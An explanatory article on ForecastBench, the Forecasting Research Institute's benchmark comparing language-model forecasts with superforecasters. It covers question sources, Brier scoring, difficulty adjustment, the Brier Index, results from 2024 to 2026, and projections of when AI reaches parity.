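# ForecastBench: comparing language models' forecasts with those of superforecasters

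## What ForecastBench asks, and whom it compares

ForecastBench is a benchmark of how accurately AI systems predict real-world events. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives large language models a new set of yes/no questions about future events and collects a probability for each. As the answers become known, FRI scores the probabilities and updates a public ranking. The ranking also has one entry for superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and one for the general public. Both human entries date from the summer of 2024. FRI announced its finding in the title of a July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. How much that finding means depends on what the questions are and how FRI obtained the human numbers.

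Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced the benchmark in September 2024 in the paper *ForecastBench*. Ezra Karger works at FRI and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. His six co-authors include Houtan Bastani of FRI and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, of FRI and the University of Pennsylvania; others came from New York University and the University of California, Berkeley. A grant from Open Philanthropy funds the work until at least mid-2027. FRI publishes the code, questions and forecasts, and some outsiders have used them to recompute the scores.

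### Superforecasters and the Brier score

The idea of a superforecaster comes from Tetlock's research. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) traces it to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that eminent geopolitical analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would follow. Their disagreement made it unclear how much they knew. One way to test such expertise is to have people state probabilities and then check them against events. Forecasting tournaments do this over many questions, and a few entrants consistently do well. Tetlock and Dan Gardner described these superforecasters in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*.

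The usual score for forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. One question in the 2024 round was whether a politician in a G20 country would claim before 2025 to have lost a major election because of a deepfake (a fabricated image, video or recording). Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance at 29%. A forecaster who agreed with them would score (0.29 − 0)², or about 0.084, if no politician made such a claim, and (0.29 − 1)², or about 0.504, if one did. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, where lower is better and 0 is perfect.

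The Brier score is also strictly proper, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has probability *p* and reports *f*. Their expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when *f* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises it to 0.25, the same as reporting 50%. The first term is largest for events with a probability near 50%, so Brier scores from two different sets of questions are hard to compare directly.

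### Why the questions concern the future

Earlier tests of language models as forecasters mostly used questions whose answers were already known, but had become known only after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. For example, "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023?" is a fair question for a model whose data stop before the end of that year, even if the person running the test knows the answer.

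Karger and colleagues object to this method for three reasons. A fixed set of past questions goes out of date because each new generation of models is trained on later text. Danny Halawi and colleagues, three of whom went on to help build ForecastBench, had assembled a set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and within months the newest models had training cutoffs after that period. Cutoffs are also imprecise. Developers estimate them from the main body of training text, but later stages of training can add more recent facts, so a model's training data may include answers to questions that resolved after its stated cutoff. Karger and colleagues also worry that developers, who have a financial interest in good results, may quietly overfit their models to a known test.

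Asking only about the future prevents leaks, since no training set can contain an outcome that does not yet exist. However, a round provides little evidence about a new model until enough questions have resolved. A model can also still copy someone else's forecast. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger raised the possibility in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that more capable models might look up relevant prediction markets unprompted. That would be legitimate forecasting in one sense, but it would make a model's own judgment harder to distinguish from the market's.

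### One round, step by step

A round begins with a question bank, which a program updates daily at 00:00 UTC. The program adds new questions, drops resolved or invalid ones and records the latest values of everything it tracks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorts the questions by subject and filters out badly made ones. The questions come from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting platforms, from which the program takes existing questions, preferring those with a lot of activity because they tend to be better. The other five are public data collections, which the program uses to fill in question templates. The counts below are from Karger and colleagues (2024).

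| Source | Question type | What it supplies | Questions in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Market | Real-money market, much of it on sports and politics | 915 |
| Metaculus | Market | Pooled forecasts of users, no trading | 722 |
| Manifold | Market | Play-money market on almost any subject | 405 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Market | Pooled forecasts, no trading | 18 |
| ACLED | Dataset | Counts of protests, riots and other conflict events | 3,220 |
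| Yahoo! Finance | Dataset | Share prices | 509 |
| Wikipedia | Dataset | Tables such as chess ratings and swimming records | 428 |
| FRED | Dataset | Economic series such as expected inflation | 166 |
| DBnomics | Dataset | Public statistics, including French weather records | 52 |

Half of the questions in that bank came from ACLED, so choosing questions at random would have made the benchmark mostly a test of forecasting political violence. FRI instead aims to take the same number of questions from each source and to spread them evenly across subjects within each source.

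The deepfake question is a market question. Metaculus wrote it and decides how it resolves. A typical dataset question from the same round was whether the daily average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on a given later date than on the day forecasts were due. Nobody trades on this question, and a good answer depends mainly on knowing Abbeville's usual temperatures in July and on the later date.

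FRI draws the question set ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to run a survey when humans are taking part. The program then stores a freeze value with every question. For a market question, this is the market price, the probability shown on the platform, whether or not people trade there with money. For a dataset question, it is the latest figure in the series, such as 17.95 °C for Abbeville. On market questions, the freeze value is somewhat less accurate than the price on the due date. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of FRI's published data, compared the two on 3,175 resolved market questions and found Brier scores of 0.084 for the freeze values and 0.077 for the due-date prices.

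Model developers get much less time than the ten days. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, FRI publishes the questions for outside teams at 00:00 UTC on the due date, and forecasts must arrive by 23:59:59 the same day. The short window and the number of questions make it impractical for a team to have people answer by hand. FRI also runs a standard group of models itself, with two kinds of prompt. One asks for a probability straight away. The other, the scratchpad prompt, has the model restate the question, list and rate reasons for no and for yes, weigh them, and then give a probability.

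A market question takes one forecast, the probability that it resolves yes. A dataset question takes up to eight, for dates 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days after the deadline. For Abbeville, the first date was July 28, 2024, and the last is July 19, 2034. The long horizons will eventually show whether forecasts remain accurate years ahead, but most are still open. The comparisons published in 2024 used only horizons up to 180 days.

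ForecastBench also resolves questions nightly. Dataset questions resolve against the newest version of the data, so a later revision to a series can change an outcome. Market questions resolve when the platform settles them, which may take a long time. One question in the 2024 set asks whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. Under the original rules, FRI provisionally scored forecasts on open market questions against the platform's price from the day before, reasoning that prices tend to become more accurate as the resolution date approaches. FRI counted a missing answer to a dataset question as 50%. It counted a missing answer to a market question as the market price on the due date, so that no team would gain an advantage merely by scraping the platforms.

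### From 1,000 questions to 500

The 2024 round had 1,000 questions, twice the present number. *ForecastBench*, a set of conference slides by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), divides them into 250 single market questions, 250 single dataset questions, and 500 pairs, split equally between the two types. For each pair, a model had to give the probability that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. The pairs tested whether a model understood how events are related. Multiplying two probabilities to get the chance of both events works for a record high in the US stock market and a Spanish win at the next World Cup, which are more or less independent, but not for a record high and an American recession. Each pair of dataset questions also had eight dates and so required 32 separate numbers, and a full round came to about 11,250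 forecasts per model.

By October 2025 a round had shrunk to 500 questions, 250 of each type, from the same nine sources. With one forecast per market question and eight per dataset question, that is at most 2,250 forecasts. The relaunch that month split the ranking into two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard covers models run without tools, added context or fine-tuning. The tournament leaderboard allows all of these, as well as combinations of models, and accepts outside submissions. According to Bastani and colleagues, prompts for dataset questions always include the current figure as a freeze value, but only tournament models receive the freeze value for market questions, which is the market price.

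In March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced a new headline measure, the Brier Index, which rescales the Brier score without changing how forecasters rank. FRI has also added a preliminary leaderboard, which lists a system once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. Systems take 50 days to appear on the tournament leaderboard. FRI has told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard. For the fall of 2026, it announced updated dataset questions, a new round with superforecasters, and quantile questions, which call for a range of values, whereas all current questions are yes-or-no. As of early December 2026, no results from a new superforecaster round appear to be public, so the human forecasts in the comparison still come from the 2024 surveys.

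### The human forecasters of 2024

Both groups of people answered questions from the same set of 200, which FRI sampled from the 1,000 given to the models, with forecasts due on July 21, 2024. The set contained no pairs, because expert time is expensive. To estimate how people would have done on pairs, Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate answers as if the events were independent, which if anything understates human performance. According to the conference slides, the set had 100 market and 100 dataset questions, but Dominus counts 90 market questions in the published file.

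FRI recruited 500 members of the general public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants. They first took a short introductory survey with comprehension and forecasting tasks, which paid $5 plus a bonus for accuracy. The main survey lasted an hour and paid $10. Each person answered 20 questions chosen at random from the 200, giving a probability and a written reason for each. Every question received at least 40 responses, with an average of 49.

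The 39 superforecasters worked under different conditions. Their exercise ran for nine days, and each was guaranteed $1,000 and could earn a bonus for individual accuracy. They too began with 20 random questions each, which they answered alone. About halfway through, FRI moved them into a group stage, where they could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss each question, and answer questions beyond their own 20. Each question received answers from at least three superforecasters, and from eight on average. Since 39 people answering 20 questions each would produce only about four answers per question, roughly half of the answers seem to have been to questions they took on voluntarily. They also recorded their search terms and the web pages they found useful.

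Both groups saw the freeze values. The survey form for the deepfake question showed the 29% from Metaculus under the heading "Last recorded value", and some superforecasters used such figures. Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

FRI then used the median of each group's answers to a question as the group's forecast. If three superforecasters said 10%, 20% and 60%, FRI calculated the Brier score from 20%. A group's median usually scores better than most of its members, because individual errors partly cancel and one extreme answer has little effect. The superforecaster entry that came first in 2024, ahead of the public and every model, was therefore the median of a small panel that had spent days on the questions and discussed them. A typical superforecaster working alone would probably have scored worse.

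## How forecasters who answered different questions are scored together

In July 2024 the superforecasters and the models answered the same questions, so Karger and colleagues could rank everyone by average Brier score. Once newer models were answering later questions, average scores were no longer a fair comparison, because a better average may only reflect easier questions. The same problem affects comparisons between people. *An IRT forecasting model*, a paper that applies methods from educational testing to forecasters, calls average Brier scores "content dependent" because people can raise or lower them by choosing which events to forecast.

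The weakness matters because questions differ so much in difficulty. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributed 62% of the variation in ForecastBench scores to these differences. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models briefings on 40 questions that ForecastBench had drawn from Metaculus and RAND. The choice of question explained 77% of the variation in the models' scores, and the choice of model explained 3.2%. Seven models are too few to measure the model's share precisely, but the question's share is plainly much larger.

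In October 2025 FRI therefore replaced the raw average with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. FRI estimates how hard each question was, subtracts that estimate from the forecaster's score on the question, and adds back the average difficulty of all questions. For dataset questions, the estimate comes from other forecasters' scores, and for market questions on the tournament leaderboard, it comes from the market price.

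### Dataset questions: linking forecasters through others

For dataset questions, FRI uses a two-way fixed-effects model, which splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, writes out a model of this kind. Applied to Brier scores, it is

*b*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *α*ᵢ + *γ*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

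Here *b*ᵢⱼ is the Brier score of forecaster *i* on question *j*, and *μ* is an overall average. *α*ᵢ measures how much worse than average the forecaster is, *γ*ⱼ measures how much harder than average the question is, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. The fitted values of *α* and *γ* are the ones that minimize the sum of the squares of *ε*ᵢⱼ.

The model can compare two forecasters who share no question, provided that others connect them. The numbers in this example are invented:

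| Forecaster | Average score, 2024 questions | Average score, 2026 questions | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 0.10 | none | 0.14 |
| Older model | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Newer model | none | 0.20 | 0.16 |

On raw scores, the panel leads the newer model by 0.10. But the older model answered both sets and did 0.08 worse on the 2026 questions, so the fixed-effects model treats those questions as 0.08 harder. It adds 0.04 to scores from 2024 and subtracts 0.04 from scores from 2026, which shrinks the panel's lead to 0.02. This equals the difference between the panel's 0.06 lead over the older model and the newer model's 0.04 lead over the older model. FRI also sets the scale so that always saying 50% scores 0.25, as it does on the raw Brier score.

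This reasoning depends on the older model forecasting as well in 2026 as it did in 2024. Suppose 0.03 of its 0.08 decline came from outdated training data. The 2026 questions would then be only 0.05 harder, and the panel's true lead would be 0.05. Newer models therefore look better than they are when the older model used to link the two sets of questions has outdated training data. According to Dominus, FRI limits this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. A model's training data can still become outdated during that year.

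The equation also assumes that a hard question is harder by the same amount for everyone. This can't be exactly right, because a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, easy or hard. The adjustment is therefore approximate, and comparisons between forecasters who answered different sets of questions rely on it more when fewer forecasters answered questions from both sets.

### Market questions: comparing everyone with the price

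For market questions, FRI can use the market price as a common reference. On the tournament leaderboard, a question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 90% and the event did not happen, the difficulty is 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% has a poor raw score of 0.64, but it is 0.17 better than the market's. Dominus reports that FRI says it chose this method so that a forecaster would rank above the market only by outperforming it.

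By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Dominus worked through their score:

- The superforecasters' raw Brier score on these questions was 0.0830.
- The market price scored 0.1003 on the same questions, so the superforecasters were better by 0.0173.
- The average difficulty of all resolved market questions in the pool was 0.0769.
- Subtracting 0.0173 from 0.0769 gives an adjusted Brier score of 0.0596.

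Their raw score was therefore worse than the pool's average market score, but they had answered questions on which the market itself did badly.

Subtracting the market's whole error is somewhat too large a correction for most forecasters. Dominus found that when the market's squared error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit. Typical entries therefore score better relative to the market when its price is badly wrong, and a set with many such questions could inflate the scores of those who answered it. The superforecasters had a harder set than average, so Dominus checked whether they benefited. He grouped questions by how close the price was to 50% and reweighted them to match the human set, using the results of the 90 entries that did not score significantly below the market. The correction was only 0.0006, and it slightly increased the superforecasters'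 advantage.

### The Brier Index

The final step turns the adjusted Brier score into the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Taking the square root returns the error to ordinary probability units, and subtracting the result from 1 makes higher numbers better. Perfect forecasts score 100%, always saying 50% scores 50%, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0%. The superforecasters' score on market questions was 0.0596, which has a square root of about 0.244, so their Brier Index was 75.6%.

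Their Brier Index of 75.6 is the score a forecaster would get by giving a probability of 75.6% to every event that happened and 24.4% to every event that did not. It is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. A forecaster who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that did not would be on the correct side every time but would have a Brier Index of just 51. Real forecasters make some large errors and many small ones, and squaring the errors gives the large ones extra weight.

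When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the index in March 2026, it wrongly described the index as strictly proper, like the Brier score. It reasoned that the index was a monotonic transformation of that score, so a better Brier score always means a better index. A reader pointed out in the comments that strict propriety does not follow from this. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an index of 58 from reporting 70%. Reporting 100% gives an index of 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, for an expected index of 70. The forecaster therefore expects a better index from exaggerating than from reporting honestly, which a strictly proper score would not allow.

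The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) thanked the reader and published a correction on March 5, showing that the incentive to exaggerate fades as the number of questions grows. On a single question, luck strongly affects the score, and the square root changes how much good and bad luck count. Over many independent questions, luck mostly averages out, so the forecasts with the best expected Brier score also have close to the best expected index. In FRI's example of ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best forecast to report was already very near 70%. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, although they are not all independent.

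The mistake did not affect the rankings, because FRI averages the Brier scores first and then takes the square root. Taking the square root of each question's score before averaging would have rewarded forecasters for the smallest average distance from the outcome, and their best strategy would have been to answer 0% or 100% to every question.

### Why the superforecasters' score fell

The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 by August on the tournament leaderboard, although they had made no new forecasts and only one more of their questions had resolved.

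The change came from the pool average that FRI adds back. As new questions resolved, many of them harder for the market, that average rose from about 0.056 to 0.077. The superforecasters' advantage over the market stayed at about 0.0173:

| | April 9, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool average (the market's own score) | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' difference from the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
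| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Brier Index of the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

Dominus inferred the April average by working backward from the published index. For August, he checked the same calculation against FRI's question-difficulty file, and the two agreed closely.

The rise in the average lowers everyone's market score, so it cannot change who is ahead on a given day, but it makes scores from different days misleading to compare. Comparing an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would overstate the superforecasters' lead by 4.7 points. The rise also shrinks the gaps between scores. The same advantage of 0.0173 over the market equaled 4.0 index points in April and 3.3 in August, because the square root magnifies differences between low Brier scores more than differences between high ones.

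A similar change occurred before the index existed. FRI reported an overall adjusted Brier score for the superforecasters of 0.081 in October 2025 and 0.086 in March 2026, though some of that change may be because more of the questions they forecast had resolved.

### What each leaderboard scores

ForecastBench's three leaderboards apply these methods differently:

| Leaderboard | Questions scored | Difficulty of market questions |
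|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Dataset only | Does not apply |
| Tournament | Dataset and market | Squared error of the due-date price |
| Baseline | Dataset and market | Two-way fixed effects |

FRI told Dominus that it treats market questions differently on the two leaderboards because tournament systems may have tools and other support, which baseline models lack. It therefore considers the market price on the due date a reasonable standard for tournament systems, but compares baseline models with one another. The market price is also a steadier reference. Dominus found that none of the 2,987 market difficulty estimates changed on the tournament leaderboard over five days in August 2026, while all of them changed on the baseline leaderboard, where the fixed-effects model is re-estimated as scores come in.

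The overall score gives dataset and market questions equal weight, regardless of how many of each a forecaster has answered. FRI averages the Brier scores for the two types and then converts the result into an index. In the April 20 ranking that Murphy reproduces, the superforecasters scored 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions. Their overall score was 70.9, below the 72.1 average of the two indexes, because FRI averages before converting.

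Because the market and dataset scores are weighted equally, a small number of market questions strongly affect the superforecasters' overall score. In August, their 57 resolved market forecasts counted as much as their 521 resolved dataset forecasts, so each market forecast had about nine times the weight of a dataset forecast. Many of the dataset forecasts concerned the same question on different dates. The market score was also much less certain. In April, its 95% confidence interval was 76.3 to 85.8, compared with 62.6 to 65.2 for the dataset score.

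Systems appear on the tournament leaderboard only after 50 days because early rankings are unstable. GPT-5, for example, first took part on August 31, 2025, and was due to appear on October 20. According to Dominus, FRI's analysis found that the stability of market rankings levels off after about 50 days, at a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Even then, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter remain there, so a newly listed system's exact rank means little.

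The preliminary leaderboard has no market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* compares using it as evidence that AI systems match superforecasters to grading only the multiple-choice part of an exam. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services and so has an interest in the answer, but the leaderboard does omit the type of question on which superforecasters had their largest lead over the nearest AI system in April.

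### How well the adjustment works

FRI tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill the researchers had set, and checked how closely each scoring method recovered the correct order. Dominus reports the results as rank correlations, where 1 means exactly the right order and 0 means no relation to it. The difficulty-adjusted Brier score reached 0.91, and the raw Brier score reached 0.64. FRI also tested two established alternatives. Metaculus's Peer Score, which compares forecasters with others on the same question, reached 0.81, and a version of the Brier Skill Score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast, reached 0.78.

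This is good evidence that the adjustment works better than a raw average when forecasters answer different questions. It is weaker evidence about a gap of one or two index points between the superforecasters and a particular AI system, because a method can rank many forecasters almost correctly and still reverse two with similar scores. A simulation also cannot show whether real models age in the way described above, or whether market prices were as accurate in 2024 as in 2026, unless its designers build those possibilities in.

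The lack of overlap is clearest for GPT-4.5, the best model on the tournament leaderboard in October 2025. OpenAI released it seven months after the superforecasters made their forecasts, in February 2025, and it answered none of the same questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that the relative performance of GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models" and that confidence in a ranking falls as overlap shrinks. For market questions, the extrapolation uses the market price instead. The superforecasters' 57 market questions all come from one round, while AI entries have answered as many as 3,076 resolved market questions from later rounds, none of which the superforecasters answered.

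Comparing two systems only on questions that both answered avoids much of this uncertainty. Murphy did this for his own forecasting system and xAI's Grok 4.20, using unadjusted scores from two ForecastBench rounds in the fall of 2025. His system had an overall Brier Index of 73.3 across both rounds, 2.8 points above Grok's 70.5. But Grok had entered only the October round, which was harder for Murphy's system than the November one. On the October questions alone, the gap was 1.4 points and not statistically significant. The superforecasters and today's models can't be compared this way until they answer the same questions, as they could in the new human round that FRI has announced.

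## Results from 2024 to 2026 and the projected dates of parity

Between 2024 and 2026, the superforecasters' lead over the best AI entry on ForecastBench shrank from clear to too small to detect. FRI changed its measure twice in that time, so scores published under different measures are not directly comparable. But on any one date, FRI scored humans and models on the same measure, so the gap between them is meaningful.

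### 2024: a clear human lead

In 2024, when humans and models still answered the same questions, the superforecasters' median forecast was the most accurate, followed by the public's median and then the best model. Karger and colleagues reported a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between the superforecasters and the best model, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times if the two were equally accurate. According to Dominus, the 2024 paper reports that all the top-performing models were given the market price on market questions, and that the best model without it was less accurate.

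Karger and colleagues also estimated how much training compute a model would need to match superforecasters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They plotted accuracy against compute and assumed that each tenfold increase in compute would improve the score by the same amount. *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, a forum post, gives their estimate as about 6.49 × 10²⁶ operations, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.69 × 10²⁵ to 8.65 × 10²⁸, an almost 900-fold range. The correlation was −0.67 (p = 0.046), which implies that the line was fitted to only about nine models. The post notes that xAI's Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, had nearly reached the central estimate. If compute kept growing at the same rate, the largest models would pass even the upper limit by June 2028. FRI's later projections used dates instead of compute.

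### October 2025 to April 2026: outside teams close in

In October 2025 the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues noted that GPT-4.5's score was 25% worse. They calculated that the superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always forecasting 50%, and GPT-4.5 had achieved 60%. They also noted that the gap of 0.020 was smaller than the 0.030 improvement from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to GPT-4.5.

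The public's median forecast had meanwhile dropped from second place to 22nd as models overtook it. Those models had basic prompts and no access to news, so Bastani and colleagues thought the results probably understated what language models could do. GPT-4.5 led the models, but its lead was less impressive because it mostly repeated the prices in its prompt on market questions. OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions.

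Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January 2026 two systems from outside teams had tied for second place, ahead of FRI's own runs of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One was a preview version of xAI's Grok 4.20, which scored 0.102, and the other came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. Both trailed the superforecasters by 0.017.

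The two teams worked very differently. xAI gave Grok the question, let it search the web and the social network X and run Python code, and averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi built a pipeline with several stages:

1. The system generates sub-questions and search queries.
2. It retrieves recent material through a search service called Tavily and filters out whatever is old or irrelevant.
3. Several language models make forecasts. In the version FRI described in January, these were o3 and GPT-5.
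4. Another language model analyzes their reasoning and produces a final forecast.
5. On market questions, the system compares this forecast with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it.

Cassi also entered a version without the last step, which scored nearly 0.01 worse and trailed the superforecasters by almost 0.027. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, so using them gave Cassi no special advantage. The company does not recalibrate its forecasts afterward, for instance by pushing them all toward 50% to correct overconfidence, because it found that current models are already fairly well calibrated.

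In March 2026 the superforecasters scored 70.6 on the new Brier Index, and the same two systems scored 67.9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared this 2.7-point gap with the 2.4-point rise in the best model score from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to the Grok preview in October 2025. At that rate, the superforecasters were a little over a year ahead.

On market questions, the superforecasters scored 80.3 in April, and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. Good Judgment converted these figures back to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, which makes the AI system's error about 50% larger. It also described an early claim of parity that did not hold up. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had dropped below them.

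### The parity report of July 2026

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, according to FRI's July report. The overall ranking took longer to change, and the superforecasters were still first on July 6 with a Brier Index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026). Lightning Rod has a commercial interest in the subject, since its own model, Foresight-v3, was fourth with 67.7. The leaderboard no longer showed the superforecasters as significantly better than the top few AI systems.

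FRI published its parity report ten days later. For each leading system, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate:

| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

FRI used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results to estimate how much a gap could vary by chance. A p-value of 0.41 means that, if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would give the superforecasters an advantage at least this large 41% of the time. Researchers usually reject the hypothesis that two forecasters are equally accurate only when the p-value is below 0.05, and all four values are well above that.

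This does not prove that the systems are equal to the superforecasters, because a test on noisy data can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a system is 2 index points worse than the superforecasters, and chance typically shifts the measured gap by about 2 points in either direction. The test would then detect the difference only if the measured gap exceeded about 3.3 points, which would happen roughly a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the system would be reported as "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters despite being worse.

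If the errors are roughly normal, a p-value near 0.15 corresponds to a superforecaster lead of about one standard error, the typical size of a chance error. The xAI and Google DeepMind results are therefore weak evidence that the superforecasters are still slightly better. Cassi's p-value of 0.41 corresponds to a lead of about a quarter of a standard error, which is close to a tie.

To demonstrate parity, FRI would have to choose a difference too small to matter, such as one index point, and show that the confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin in either direction. FRI reported no such test, and the data probably would not meet this standard, because in April the interval for the superforecasters' market score alone was almost ten points wide. FRI was suitably cautious in its conclusion, writing "likely" in the title and saying the results fit parity better than an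 AI lead.

#### Cassi's lead on market questions

The report's other main finding was that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. An anonymous entry also ranked above them. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting skill because they often call for judgment about one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up data and working out how often something happens, which language models do easily.

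Dominus dates Cassi's first appearance above the superforecasters to June 29. On August 10, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The superforecasters' score had fallen since April, mainly because the question pool became harder, so comparing with the market price shows more clearly that AI systems improved substantially. In April, the best AI system's Brier score was about 0.0025 worse than the market's. By August, Cassi's new entry was 0.0220 better than the market, and the superforecasters were still 0.0173 better.

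It is much less clear that Cassi is now ahead of the superforecasters. Its advantage over the market is 0.0047 larger than theirs, but the 95% intervals for the two advantages are much wider than that, running from 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi and from 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters.

#### Seventeen systems on the preliminary leaderboard

FRI also reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Until shortly before, only Google DeepMind's green-tree had done so. The company Torchcast held the top three places with a system of several AI agents that analyze a question, gather evidence and propose forecasts, using both Torchcast's own models and commercial ones. FRI expected many of the 17 to stay ahead on dataset questions once they reached the tournament leaderboard, because its analysis had found early rankings fairly stable.

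Three of Google DeepMind's four models had lost their lead within weeks in the spring, so any one of these 17 results could reverse. It is less likely that all of them will, but they aren't independent, because FRI compared every system with the same superforecaster score. If the difficulty adjustment makes that score too low, all 17 systems will look better than they should in the comparison.

#### The standings since August

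The latest published comparison appears to be Dominus's from August. On November 19, the blogger Scott Alexander still relied on the July report when he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question.

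Results from FRI's planned superforecaster round do not appear to be public yet. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July report, argues that another round like the one in 2024 would merely "reset the clock", because the new human scores would immediately start to become outdated as AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing competition in which people can update their forecasts and real decision-makers propose the questions.

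### How FRI projected the date of parity

In a podcast episode before the October 2025 results, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two. To address their disagreement, FRI plotted the leaderboard scores of the models that were the best of their time against dates, fitted a straight line, and extended it to the superforecasters' score. As of October 2025, the models on this trend were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year and would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

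A line through few points is sensitive to the choice of points. GPT-4 scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 almost two years later. A line through those two scores would have reached the superforecasters' 0.081 around mid-2026, several months before FRI's projected date.

FRI updated the projection twice in the following months:

| Published | Measure | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
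| October 2025 | Adjusted Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | Adjusted Brier score | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026 | Adjusted Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

FRI also projected parity separately for the two question types. In October it expected parity in June 2026 on dataset questions and March 2026 on market questions. In January it kept the June date for dataset questions and moved the date for market questions to August. All these dates are earlier than the overall date of November 2026, probably because different models led on each type. In October, o3 was best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, but a single system had to do well on both to advance the overall line.

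The projected parity date for market questions was especially uncertain, with an interval from March 2025 to December 2028. Models on the tournament leaderboard could copy the market price, which is hard to improve on, and this probably flattened the trend. Scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year there, compared with 0.036 a year on the baseline leaderboard, where models didn't see prices.

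#### Why the new measure delayed parity by two months

The projected date moved from March to May 2027 because FRI fitted a straight line to Brier Index scores instead of Brier scores, not because of new evidence about the models. The index uses a square root, so steady improvement in Brier scores becomes accelerating improvement in the index. A straight line through past index scores leaves out this acceleration and reaches the superforecasters' score later.

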